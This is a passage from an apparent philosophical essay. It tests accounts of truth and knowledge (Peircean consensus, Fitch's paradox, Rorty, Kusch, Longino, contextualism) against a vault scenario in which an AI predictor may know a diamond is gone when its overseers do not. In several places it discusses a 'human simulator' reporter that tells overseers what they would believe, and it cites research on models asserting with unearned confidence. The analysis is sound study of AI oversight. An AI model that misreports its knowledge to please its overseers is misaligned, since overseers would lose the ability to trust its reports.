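Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, argued that readers should never have been confident that this made Putnam a follower of Peirce. One difference is that Peirce described a single long inquiry heading towards a final opinion, while Putnam's formula can apply to one statement at a time. Putnam later gave the example of judging whether there is a chair in his study, for which the ideal conditions are being in the study, in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear head. A person can meet these conditions without waiting for the end of science.

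It is harder to say in general which conditions are ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of the problems that led Putnam to abandon the view. He would have needed the God's-eye view he had rejected to judge from outside every theory that conditions are ideal, and judging this from inside his current theory would have been circular. The problem matters for the vault because the overseers might regard conditions as ideal when every sensor is working properly, and every sensor seems to be working properly in the unknown-physics case. By the mid-1990s Putnam accepted that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that actually obtain.

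In a 1973 essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a statement is true if everyone who could join a discussion of it would agree to it. The discussion had to be open to all, give everyone an equal chance to make and challenge claims, and be settled only by the better argument. These conditions rule out agreement that comes from fear or rank, but they still allow good arguments for a false conclusion. If the overseers had a perfectly free discussion with only the video to go on, they would agree that the diamond was in place. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas gave up the theory for claims about the world, because even a claim with ideal support may turn out to be false. He kept a version of it for moral claims.

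Cheryl Misak returned to Peirce but dropped the appeals to fate and ideal conditions. On her reading, a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired into the matter as far as we fruitfully could. She argues that if we could no longer improve a belief, it would be pointless to refuse to call it true. She does not offer this as a definition. Heney (2022) notes in *Truth, pragmatic theory of* that Misak takes the distinctively pragmatist project to be exploring the role of truth in assertion, belief and inquiry.

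Misak accepts that we can never tell whether a belief is true in this sense, since more inquiry might always overturn it. The notion may still be useful. Huw Price, who holds a related view, argues that we need truth in order to disagree properly. Without it, people could criticise each other only for being insincere or for lacking evidence. If the predictor can make assertions at all, it and the overseers might both be sincere and have good evidence by their own standards. The norm of truth would still give them a reason to try to resolve their difference.

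Correspondence theorists can accept nearly all of this. They would agree that truth is a norm of assertion and add that a true belief has to match the world. A real alternative to the correspondence account requires the stronger view that being true *consists in* being what inquiry would settle on, and the main objections apply to that view.

### Facts that leave no trace

Peirce considered forgotten details of history, lost books and buried secrets, which seem beyond recovery. He replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that a question with a clear meaning would stay unanswered if inquiry were carried far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have said that we could learn what the stars are made of, and that nobody can guess what people would learn from a billion years of science.

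The stars are a convenient example, though, because starlight carries evidence of their composition. Suppose someone melts the tossed coin from the first section before anyone sees how it landed. Any slight effects of the landing on the table might soon become too scattered to recover, and more inquiry would not necessarily help, since the evidence decays in the meantime. Peirce could insist that some trace always survives, but a theory of truth should not have to depend on a claim about physics.

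A better reply is to imagine inquiry starting earlier. If someone had looked at the coin, they would have seen heads, and everyone else who looked would have agreed. In 1878 Peirce was reluctant to treat such conditionals as facts. He discussed a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He wrote that calling that diamond soft would not be false, only an awkward use of the word. In 1905 he changed his mind and held that it is a real fact that the diamond would have resisted scratching. He needed this change because, on his earlier view, whether the coin came up heads might also have been just a matter of language.

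But the natural explanation of why people who looked would have agreed on heads is that the coin had come up heads. In that case the fact explains the agreement, and the agreement does not seem to make the claim true. A defender can say that truth and ideal agreement always go together and leave open which explains the other. This position is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the theory a rival to correspondence.

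Peirce also called convergence a "great hope" of investigators. Perhaps inquirers only need to hope that their current question has an answer they could reach, without claiming that every question does. This hope explains why people bother to investigate, but it does not resolve the case of the coin. Someone who still defines truth by agreement may have to conclude that "it came up heads" was neither true nor false, which is hard to believe of an ordinary coin.

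### When checking would change the answer

Imagining an earlier inquiry causes trouble when the inquiry would change what it investigates. Suppose the vault has a mechanism that puts the diamond back whenever someone comes in to check. The diamond is gone now, but inspectors would find it on the pedestal and agree that it was there. If a claim is true whenever ideal inquirers would believe it, it follows that the diamond is still there, which is false. Philosophers use the term "conditional fallacy" for the mistake of defining something by what would happen under certain conditions when those conditions would change the thing itself.

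Alvin Plantinga gave a more general version in 1982. Brogaard and Salerno, in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, state his target as the view that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if an ideally rational community would believe it in ideal circumstances for inquiry. Suppose the statement "circumstances are not ideal for inquiry" is true. By the definition, an ideal community in ideal circumstances would believe that its circumstances were not ideal. But presumably an ideal community would not make that mistake, so the statement cannot be true. Since the definition is supposed to hold necessarily, it follows that circumstances are necessarily ideal for inquiry.

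Plantinga did not think this refuted the view. He argued that the only sensible way to hold it is to believe in God, presumably because an all-knowing being who exists necessarily would provide the ideal circumstances. Most people who define truth by agreement have not wanted that conclusion. Brogaard and Salerno observe that whether circumstances are ideal seems to be contingent.

The obvious repair is to ask what ideal inquirers would conclude about our circumstances rather than their own. The inspectors could study the mechanism and work out that the pedestal was empty until they arrived. This works only if they can find evidence of how things were before, so it does not help with facts that have left no trace. It also requires people who exist only in a hypothetical situation to have thoughts about the real one, and it is difficult to explain how they could.

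### Fitch's proof

The third objection is a short proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports that Fitch learned of it from an anonymous referee in 1945, and that sixty years later researchers identified the referee as Alonzo Church. Fitch used the result in a discussion of value and apparently saw nothing paradoxical in it. In the 1970s other philosophers took it to refute any view on which all truths are knowable.

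The ideal-consensus account seems to be such a view. If a claim is true only when inquirers would eventually settle on it, it should at least be possible for someone to know it. Write K*p* for "someone, at some time, knows that *p*". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ◇ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it is necessary that". The principle that every truth is knowable is then

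for every *p*, *p* → ◇K*p*.

The proof needs four further rules. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them (rule A). Knowledge is factive, so if someone knows that *p*, then *p* is true (rule B). Whatever logic alone can prove is necessarily true (rule C), and whatever is necessarily false is impossible (rule D). Lines 1 to 6 show that nobody could know a certain kind of claim, and the remaining lines apply the principle to it.

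| Line | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Suppose someone knows this: *p* is true and nobody ever knows that *p*. |
| 2 | K*p* ∧ K¬K*p* | Then someone knows that *p*, and someone knows that nobody ever knows it (rule A). |
| 3 | K*p* ∧ ¬K*p* | So someone knows that *p*, and nobody ever does (rule B). |
| 4 | ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | That is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 1 is false. |
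| 5 | □¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Line 4 used only logic, so it is necessary (rule C). |
| 6 | ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | So nobody could possibly know that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it (rule D). |
| 7 | *p* ∧ ¬K*p* | Now suppose that *p* really is a truth that nobody ever knows. |
| 8 | (*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) → ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | If every truth is knowable, this truth is too. |
| 9 | ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | So someone could know it (lines 7 and 8). |
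| 10 | ¬(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Line 9 contradicts line 6, so the supposition in line 7 is false. |
| 11 | *p* → K*p* | So if *p* is true, someone at some time knows it. |

Since *p* could be any claim, if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known, which is absurd. If a coin came up heads and nobody ever knows that it did, someone could still have found out by looking at it. But nobody could know that it came up heads *and* that nobody ever knows it did, because learning the first half would make the second half false.

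One way to resist the argument is to use intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the idea that truth in mathematics is a matter of proof. In this logic two negations do not cancel out, so the step from line 10 to line 11 fails. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that a believer in knowable truth could then accept that no truths are unknown and still deny that all truths are known. However, line 10 still implies that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then *p* is false. Since nobody ever knows whether the coin came up heads, it follows both that it did not come up heads and that it is false that it did not. To avoid this contradiction, an intuitionist has to deny that there are any coins whose result nobody ever knows. That does not look right, although a similar denial may be tolerable in mathematics.

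Dorothy Edgington proposed changing the principle instead. A spectator at a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. Similarly, someone in another possible situation might know that, in *our* situation, the coin came up heads and nobody ever found out. Williamson objected that this person's "actually" would refer to their own situation, and that they have no causal contact with ours. Edgington later answered that they might share part of our history. For example, their situation could be just like ours until the coin landed, after which somebody looked.

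Neil Tennant kept the principle but limited it to claims that a person could know without contradiction, which excludes the claim in line 7. Critics called this ad hoc. Williamson tried to bring the paradox back with a different sort of claim. Let *p* be "there is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot", and suppose that *p* is true but nobody ever knows it. Then the claim "*p*, and if anyone ever knows *p*, the number of books on a certain desk is even" is also true, because its "if" clause is false. The same claim with "odd" is true for the same reason. Anyone who knew either claim would also know *p*, so the number would have to be even if they knew the first and odd if they knew the second. But no number can be both. Tennant replied that one of the two claims could not be known without contradiction. If there are thirteen books, for example, knowing the first claim would imply that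 thirteen is even.

Michael Dummett restricted the principle to basic statements and built up the truth of complex ones from their parts. This seems less arbitrary than excluding the awkward cases, though it also leaves out many complex claims that people can easily know. Under either restriction, the account of truth as what inquirers would agree on no longer covers every claim. But the problem is limited, since Fitch's proof gives no reason to think that a claim like "The diamond is gone," which isn't about what anyone knows, is unknowable.

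### What the predictor knows

Peirce, Putnam and Misak were explaining truth, not giving a full theory of knowledge. Their view needs a further condition to exclude lucky guesses, and the natural one is that the believer's grounds would also survive more inquiry. On the ideal-consensus account, then, the predictor knows that *p* and its overseers do not if

1. inquirers would settle on *p* if they carried inquiry into the matter far enough,
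2. the predictor believes that *p*, or has an internal state that does the work of a belief,
3. further inquiry would also endorse the way the predictor reached that state, and
4. the overseers do not yet believe that *p*, or believe it on grounds that further inquiry would reject.

The word "yet" matters. On this account, what the predictor knows is always something that inquirers could come to agree on.

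In the swapped-diamond case, anyone who inspected the stone properly would find that it was a fake, and further inquiry would not reverse that finding. So, if the predictor's methods are sound, it knows that the diamond is gone and the overseers do not, whether or not the predictor counts as an inquirer.

The unknown-physics case depends heavily on how much inquiry we allow. If we allow only what human scientists could do with their present theories and instruments, they would agree that the missing diamond is still there, since the video and every instrument indicate that it is. The account would then imply that the overseers' belief was true and the predictor's false. Peirce would have rejected any such limit, because he thought the whole human race could agree on something for as long as the race lasts and still be wrong. With no limit, inquirers might discover the new physics, correct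 for its effects and conclude that the diamond is gone. The predictor would then already know this. The commenter who said that a pragmatist must rule out examples of this kind was right only about pragmatists who set a limit or who make human science the only judge.

It is less clear whether the predictor is one of the inquirers. Peirce allowed for non-human inquirers, but he expected them to be disposed to investigate, and he thought investigation begins with doubt. A model that only forecasts video does not obviously doubt anything or look for evidence. A system that designed experiments to settle what had happened in the vault would be a better candidate. Peirce's idea of an intellectual relation raises a further difficulty, because the overseers cannot exchange reasons with the predictor without a reporter. A direct translator could make that exchange possible, but a human simulator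 would only repeat what the overseers already think.

Whether the predictor counts as an inquirer may matter only if humans could never understand the evidence it uses. Otherwise, humans could study the predictor as they would study readings from a telescope, and whatever they learned would be part of their own inquiry. If humans could never understand the evidence and only humans count as inquirers, no inquiry would end in agreement that the diamond is gone, so on this account the predictor does not know that it is gone. If the predictor also counts, or other machines that could check its work do, they might agree that the diamond is gone even though no human ever did.

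Fitch's proof gives a reason not to count only humans as inquirers. Suppose the diamond is gone and no human ever finds out. No human could know both of these facts, because knowing the first would make the second false. A machine could know both without contradiction, but someone who defines truth by human agreement has to deny that it could.

In the no-counterpart case, the first problem is to decide what the predictor believes. Peirce's rule about meaning answers this directly: two beliefs are the same if they would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances, however different they seem. If the predictor's state would guide action in every way that the belief "the diamond is gone" would, the two are the same belief expressed differently, and the verdict is the same as in the unknown-physics case. The match would have to cover what a jeweller would find on the pedestal and whether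 the thieves' van was worth searching, as well as the video.

If the two differ in some of these consequences, the predictor believes something else. It can know that other thing only if inquirers could come to understand it and would then agree on it. If humans cannot, a community of machines might. But a thousand copies of the same predictor would not be much of a community, because they would have agreed from the start. Peirce was impressed when people who began with opposed views and used different methods reached the same result.

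## Knowledge as a standing granted by an actual community

Nobody can consult the unlimited community of inquirers that Peirce described, so someone who wants to find out whether a claim counts as knowledge has to ask a journal, a court or a colleague. They apply the standards they already have. On the actual-community account, once they have done so, there is no further question about whether the claim is *really* knowledge. Richard Rorty is the best-known philosopher with a view of this kind, and the first commenter on the diamond problem had him in mind.

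### Rorty on solidarity

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty argued that to justify a belief is to defend it to other people by standards they accept. He thought it was a mistake to look for an underlying relation between minds and objects that makes this practice legitimate. On his view, when astronomers say that Le Verrier knew of a new planet, they are granting that he was entitled to his claim. Williamson would think they are describing a special state of Le Verrier's mind.

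Rorty's essay *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985) contrasts people who make sense of their lives through their contribution to a community with people who do so through their relation to a nonhuman reality. Realists want the community's practices to rest on contact with that reality. Rorty instead explained objectivity in terms of community, suggesting that the wish for objectivity is only the wish to agree with as many people as possible. He accepted that a justified belief may not be true, but took this to mean only that somebody may come up with a better idea, and he saw no need to appeal to an ideal end of inquiry.

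Rorty also denied that every belief is as good as every other. He thought we have to judge by our own community's procedures because we have no others, although we can try to bring more people into the community. Dzhokhadze (2020) observes in *Sotsioetnotsentrizm Rorti* that most people do not share Rorty's own view that beliefs don't represent reality. If justification is acceptance by one's community, that view seems unjustified. Rorty could reply that he was recommending a change in how people talk, and that recommendations usually start out unpopular.

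### Knowledge as a shared status

In *The Community of Knowledge* (1986), Michael Welbourne argued that telling somebody something can pass on knowledge itself, so the hearer's reasons for believing it are irrelevant. Most philosophers suppose instead that the hearer receives a claim and then needs a reason to believe it. On Welbourne's view, if Galle tells a friend that he has found the planet, and the friend believes him, the two now share the knowledge and can act on it together, provided that Galle himself knew it.

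Martin Kusch thinks that telling can also create knowledge. Henderson's *Knowledge by Agreement*, a review of Kusch's 2002 book of the same name, explains that Kusch compares being known to being married. A couple become married when someone with the right standing pronounces them married. A community similarly makes a claim knowledge, but its pronouncement is spread over many conversations in which people assert the claim, rely on it and hold each other to it. For Kusch, the group is the primary knower, and a person knows only as a member of it. He treats justification the same way, as whatever would bring the people around you to agree. Some communities take a stranger's word and others ask for credentials, and he thinks philosophers are wrong to turn either habit into a general rule.

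Kusch builds on the work of Barry Barnes and David Bloor, sociologists at Edinburgh who wanted to explain scientific beliefs in the same way as any other beliefs. Bloor's rule of symmetry requires the same types of cause to explain true beliefs and false ones. A historian who follows it cannot say that astronomers believed in Neptune because it existed and in Vulcan because they were credulous. The historian has to include Le Verrier's reputation, his success with Newton's theory and other people's reports in both explanations.

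This is a rule of method, and someone could follow it while thinking that Neptune is real and Vulcan is not. In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, Kusch distinguishes this rule from a more radical claim that Barnes and Bloor also made, that it makes no sense to call a standard really rational as opposed to locally accepted. Only the radical claim bears directly on what knowledge is.

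### Longino's four conditions

If any agreement could confer knowledge, a frightened or lazy community would know as much as a careful one. Helen Longino's account is meant to avoid this. She starts from the gap between data and theories. Suppose a hormone and a kind of behaviour regularly occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones tend to be causes in such processes and not by-products. Researchers often make assumptions like this without noticing, and their social values can enter the same way. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, argues that logic and observation cannot remove all such assumptions, so people with different assumptions have to criticise each other's. She proposes four conditions for a community in which criticism works:

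1. There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time because of it.
3. There are public standards that critics can appeal to, and that are themselves open to criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is equal, but in a "tempered" way.

Tempered equality means that any point of view starts with a claim to be heard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism.

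A theory is acceptable in a community at a given time if the community's data support it, the reasoning and assumptions behind it have survived criticism from as many points of view as the community can reach, and the four conditions hold. Longino calls this justification in the narrow sense. Justification in the broad sense would require a theory to survive criticism from every point of view, inside and outside the community. The difference matters because people rarely criticize an assumption they all share.

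In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino holds that for content to count as knowledge, it must be acceptable to the community and also conform to its object well enough for the community to carry out its projects. A map can conform this well while leaving most things out, so two theories that cannot be combined might both count as knowledge. Her view therefore combines a social account of justification with a requirement that knowledge loosely match the world.

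### Why knowledge might be social all the way down

The best argument for the actual-community account begins with how little any one person can check. John Hardwig described particle physics experiments in which each specialist contributes something that the others cannot assess. When the team announces a result, nobody on it fully understands the evidence. Hardwig thought that either the team knows the result although no member does, or people can know things without having the evidence. He disliked both options, but Kusch readily accepts the first.

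The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives two reasons to doubt that individuals could check for themselves that other people are generally reliable. Children would have to test many reports from many speakers before believing their parents, and they could hardly learn the language they need for this without believing somebody. Adults have not done anything close to the necessary testing either.

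This establishes that people depend on each other for knowledge, but not yet that the community's acceptance is what *makes* something knowledge. A correspondence theorist can say that we rely on others because they are often right. The second half of the argument is meant to close that gap by challenging the idea that a belief can be right by anything other than some community's standards.

Relativists often cite the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the earth goes round the sun. Galileo trusted the telescope on such questions, while Bellarmine deferred to scripture. Each could defend his standards only by using them, which is circular. Relativists argue that neither could therefore justify a belief that his own standards were better. They conclude that there are no facts about which standards are correct, because if there were, people should be able to form justified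 beliefs about them.

### Does relativism undermine itself?

Paul Boghossian set out that argument in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) to reject it. He replied that people are entitled to use the standards they already have, and need to defend them only on encountering an alternative impressive enough to raise real doubts. He also questioned whether Bellarmine's standards were a rival to Galileo's. Bellarmine used his eyes to see that the sun was shining or the moon was half full. If he then refused to let observation count about the heavens, and had no reason for the exception, he was incoherent. If he did have a reason, such as evidence that the Bible is the word of God, his basic standards were much like Galileo's. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* (2021), Vanrie and Van Dyck argue that this account distorts the dispute.

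Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, gives a quicker reply. The relativist's objection that a circular defence cannot justify anything is itself a claim about what justifies what, yet the relativist denies that there are objective facts about justification.

Boghossian's main objection is that relativists have trouble explaining how they can accept their own standards. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, points out that a standard such as "seeing something is a good reason to believe it" looks like a general claim about justification, true or false without qualification. Relativists hold that no such claim is simply true, so they cannot believe their own standard. They might say that it is incomplete until we add "according to our system", much as "Tom is taller than" needs another name, but it is hard to see how anyone could accept incomplete sentences. Or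 they might treat standards as commands, such as "Believe what you see!", but commands require things, and many standards only permit them. And if someone accepts a command because following it leads to true beliefs, then a command that leads to false ones is, in a plain sense, worse, which relativists deny.

Kusch answers that the Edinburgh sociologists never thought of standards as lists of general claims. On their view, people learn a word like "justified" from examples and extend it to new cases by judging what is similar enough. Past examples don't determine how to judge the next case, so the community has to reach at least a temporary agreement about it. This avoids Boghossian's question about whether the relativist believes the general claims, but a similar question arises about each particular judgment. People who call a belief unjustified usually mean that others ought to give it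 up, and it isn't clear why they should think so if another community's opposite verdict is no less correct.

The argument continued in 2026, when a report on the state of the humanities, which Boghossian co-wrote, called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". Leiter (2026) objected in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* that the report had ignored philosophers who think that justification depends on practical interests. Boghossian explained that by relativism the report meant only the view that standards for belief are always relative to moral or practical values. Kusch's view does not obviously fit that description, since a community could agree on standards without basing them on such values.

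### Judging communities by their results

Goldman agrees that knowledge depends heavily on other people, but thinks we should judge social practices by whether they lead to true beliefs. If *p* is true, a practice does well by raising people's credence in *p* from 0.7 to 0.9, and badly by lowering it. On this view, courts, newspapers and scientific journals vary in reliability, much like the mental processes in Goldman's theory of justification.

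Goldman also argues that those who avoid the notion of truth rely on it in their own work, since sociologists of science watch laboratories closely and search archives to get the story right. He is harsher about the idea that communities create facts. Bruno Latour once denied that the pharaoh Ramses II could have died of tuberculosis, on the grounds that Robert Koch did not discover the bacillus until 1882. Goldman asks what happens to a bacillus when scientists stop believing in it, or when 273 biochemists accept it and 271 don't. These questions count against Latour's remark, but Bloor's rule of symmetry does not imply that communities create facts.

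Defenders of the actual-community account can ask how Goldman would find out which practices lead to truth without using some community's practices. Mathematics sometimes helps, since one can prove that certain ways of combining expert opinions make a group more accurate. In other cases, later evidence shows that a practice is unreliable. Medieval courts gave up trial by ordeal partly because other people confessed, or new witnesses appeared, after the ordeal had convicted someone. Rorty would rightly say that this only compares an old practice with one we like better. But the people who gave up the ordeal did so because it had condemned the innocent, and it is hard to state that reason without mentioning who had actually committed the crime.

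Goldman's test also gives results that a test of agreement could not. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities of researchers who share evidence about two rival theories. When everyone talked to everyone, the community sometimes settled permanently on the wrong theory. When each researcher talked to only two neighbours, the community took longer to agree but was more likely to be right. Later work found that this difference nearly vanishes in larger groups, or when one theory is much better than the other, so the result doesn't show that researchers should generally talk less. But both kinds of community end in agreement, and we can distinguish good agreement from bad in the model only because it specifies which theory is correct.

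### Wegener and the geologists

Henderson's main objection to Kusch is that a whole community can be wrong. The ancients agreed that heavenly bodies move in unchanging circles, and we agree that they don't. If agreement makes a judgement true, either both judgements are true or the ancients meant something else by their words. Kusch sometimes says that a later community can reclassify an earlier judgement as incorrect. Henderson asks whether doing so would be a mistake on Kusch's account.

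The problem is sharper when someone at the time disagreed and was right. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He cited the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, the matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. His opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and objected, correctly, that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. American geologists mostly rejected the theory at a symposium in New York in 1926, and Wegener died in 1930. Most geologists did not accept that the continents had moved until the 1960s, after studies of the ocean floor.

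On the correspondence account, it was true in 1926 that the continents had moved, and whether Wegener knew it depends on his link to the fact. A tracking theorist could say he knew, because if the continents had stayed put, the rocks and fossils would probably not have matched so well and he would not have believed in drift. A process reliabilist might hesitate, because Wegener also trusted poor measurements that put Greenland's movement at many metres a year. He may also have known on the ideal-consensus account, since later researchers accepted his conclusion and much of his evidence, though not the forces he proposed to explain drift.

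On Kusch's account, Wegener did not know that the continents had moved, because geologists had not granted his claim the standing of knowledge. Worse, those geologists apparently did know that the continents had never moved, until their successors withdrew that standing. One could reply that Wegener belonged to another community, since the South African geologist Alexander du Toit and others accepted drift in the 1920s. But if a handful of supporters is enough, almost any claim counts as knowledge in some community, and if it isn't, defenders of the account have to say how large or how expert a community must be.

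Rorty would say that Wegener could not justify his belief to most of his peers, and that we judge by our own standards when we call him right. Both points are correct, but they leave out that the continents were moving while the geologists denied it. Rorty could admit this only as one more thing that we now believe. Bloor's rule does better here because it excludes the flattering story in which Wegener recognized the truth and everyone else rejected it out of prejudice. That story is bad history, since the objection about forces was a good one.

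Longino's account gives the most believable verdict. Drift was not acceptable among American geologists in 1926, so Wegener's claim was not knowledge in that community. But their belief in fixed continents was not knowledge either, because it did not conform to its object. Her conditions also help us judge how the geologists treated him. They had places for criticism, and he revised his book several times in response to it. If some dismissed him because he was a meteorologist, they broke the condition of tempered equality. However, the conformity requirement is what prevents the majority's false belief from counting as knowledge, and correspondence theorists have always asked for something like it.

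### Whether a machine can give reasons

If knowledge is a standing among people who ask for and give reasons, a machine may have to take part in that practice to know anything. Recent writers have mostly discussed this with regard to language models, which at least produce sentences that look like reasons.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models are not the kind of thing that can know. They describe a model as choosing each next piece of text by probability, so the same process produces true and false sentences, and nothing inside the model distinguishes them. They compare human and machine judgement at seven stages and find a large difference at each. For example, models produce an answer without checking their own confidence as people do. They warn that a fluent answer gives its reader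 the feeling of knowing even though nobody has exercised judgement.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) starts from the idea that a person who asserts something presents themselves as being in a position to know it. DeVilling argues that models assert things without being in that position, because training rewards the answers people prefer, and people prefer confident ones. In October 2024, a commercial model with no clock gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised when the user questioned it. Even accurate probabilities would not solve the problem. A model could be 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and get 35 right, which is perfect calibration, and still state all 50 without qualification. DeVilling's evidence comes from models of 2022 to 2024, and the fault lies in what their training rewarded. This is a reason to train models differently, but it does not prove that no model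 could stand behind what it asserts.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions with a model isolated from such support. A telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember as people do, yet both help to produce knowledge when people control what goes in, check what comes out and take responsibility for using it. In their view, legitimacy belongs to the whole practice and not to the model, which cannot be responsible for anything.

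Anyone who holds the actual-community account should agree with Cabitza and Colombo on this point. If a community confers knowledge, facts about how a machine generates its words cannot settle whether it has knowledge. Mathematicians, for instance, accept machine-found proofs that pass their checks. But this reply helps only where people can check the machine's output, and in the vault they often cannot.

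Longino's conditions make the difficulty more exact. Suppose first that the predictor only outputs video and nobody can question it. The overseers can criticise its forecasts among themselves, but it never responds, and retraining would change its forecasts without answering anyone. Critics can't appeal to its standards, because these are encoded in its parameters. It would lose any claim to be heard that it started with, because it doesn't reply. Any standing its output has then comes from the people who have tested it, as with a telescope.

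Suppose the predictor can answer questions through a reporter. Asked for evidence that the diamond is gone, it names a moment in the video and a test that would reveal a fake, and its forecasts improve when an overseer finds an error in its reasoning. It would then seem to be taking part in the inquiry, but a human simulator might look much the same. Because it was trained to say what the overseers would believe, it would defend its answers in terms they find persuasive. It might also concede a point while the predictor's forecasts stayed exactly as they were. The condition about responding to criticism therefore has to apply to the predictor's forecasts as well as the reporter's words. A human simulator would also be a poor critic by Longino's standards, because it shares all the overseers' assumptions, which are what they most need someone else to question.

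### What the predictor knows

On the actual-community account, the predictor knows that *p* and its overseers do not if

1. an actual community, by its own standards, counts the predictor as a knower on the question whether *p*,
2. the predictor's answer to that question is *p*, and
3. the community does not count the overseers as knowing that *p*, perhaps because they have not heard the answer.

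Longino would add that *p* must conform to its object.

If the overseers are themselves the community, they cannot agree that the diamond is in place and also grant that the predictor knows it is gone. But they can still satisfy the definition by granting the predictor standing in advance. Patients say that a laboratory knows their results before they do, because they already accept what it will report. Similarly, if the overseers had tested the predictor against many known thefts and agreed to trust its reports over the camera's, it could know things they had not yet heard.

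Nobody has granted the predictor that standing in the three test cases, so in the swapped-diamond case it does not know that the diamond is gone. Whether the overseers know that the diamond is still there depends on whose standards count. If their own agreement is enough, Kusch would have to say that they do. But they belong to a wider community that includes jewellers, who would not accept a video as proof that a stone is genuine. By that community's standards, the overseers don't know either.

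No such solution is available in the unknown-physics case. The overseers have met every standard of any existing community, and everyone agrees that the diamond is there. On Kusch's account, the overseers know that it is there, and the predictor, though right, has no knowledge of the matter. Rorty would call the overseers justified and add only that somebody may one day have a better idea. For Longino, neither side knows, since the overseers' belief does not conform to the facts and no community has accepted the predictor's. Granting the predictor standing in advance could change the verdict on it, but the community would have to decide whether tampering by unknown means was enough like the thefts it had tested, and its past practice would not settle that question.

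In the no-counterpart case, the community cannot grant standing to a claim it cannot state. It could still trust the predictor as an instrument for forecasting video. The overseers might invent a word for the predictor's state and agree on when to use it. For Kusch, that agreement would give the word its meaning, and until they reached it, the predictor would not know that the diamond was gone, however well it forecast the video.

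## Knowledge as depending on context and on what is at stake

On the actual-community account, whether the overseers knew the diamond was in place depended on whether their own standards or the jewellers' counted. Contextualists also think standards for knowing vary, but they normally deny that meeting a standard can turn a false belief into knowledge. A reader commenting on the diamond problem used "contextualism" for the view that people use "knowledge" differently in different settings. The philosophical position is narrower, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

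### The bank cases

Keith DeRose introduced the best-known example in 1992. He and his wife are driving home on a Friday with their pay cheques, and the queues at the bank are long. Nothing much depends on depositing the money that day. DeRose remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows it will be open tomorrow. In a second version, they have just written a very large and important cheque, which will bounce if the money isn't in their account by Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He is as confident as before, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and check. In both versions the bank does open on Saturday.

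DeRose thinks what he says is true each time, although his evidence is the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains that, on his view, the standard he has to meet changes. Contextualists disagree about what kind of standard this is. *S Knows That P* explains that Stewart Cohen and David Lewis think the required strength of evidence varies, while DeRose and Mark Heller think the required reliability does. In a strict context, a belief would have to track the truth across a wider range of possible situations.

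The bank cases can't separate contextualism from related views, because DeRose is the speaker, the person who may or may not know, and the person judging the claim. It helps to give these roles to different people. Schaffer and Knobe (2012), in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, imagine a speaker called Ann, who says "Keith knows that the bank will be open tomorrow." For contextualists, Ann's situation sets the standard. On an interest-relative account, which Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, John Hawthorne, and Jason Stanley developed in the early 2000s, the stakes for Keith matter. On John MacFarlane's relativism, the standard depends on whoever is assessing the claim, who might be Ann herself at a later time.

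Suppose Ann says this on Friday afternoon, when nobody has much at stake. That evening an urgent bill arrives for either her or Keith, and she considers repeating the same words.

| Account | Ann's afternoon claim, if the bill is Ann's | The same words that evening, if the bill is Ann's | The same words that evening, if the bill is Keith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | True | False | True, unless Ann adopts Keith's standard |
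| Interest-relative account | True | True | False |
| Relativism | False, as Ann assesses it in the evening | False | True, as Ann assesses it |

### Lewis's definition

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, started from a conflict. It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but hasn't ruled out every way of being wrong about it. Yet if knowledge requires ruling out hallucinogens in the tap water and conspiracies to deceive us, people know almost nothing. Lewis's way out was to look at the word "every". Someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty isn't talking about all the glasses in the world. In the same way, he proposed that

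S knows that P if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that we are properly ignoring.

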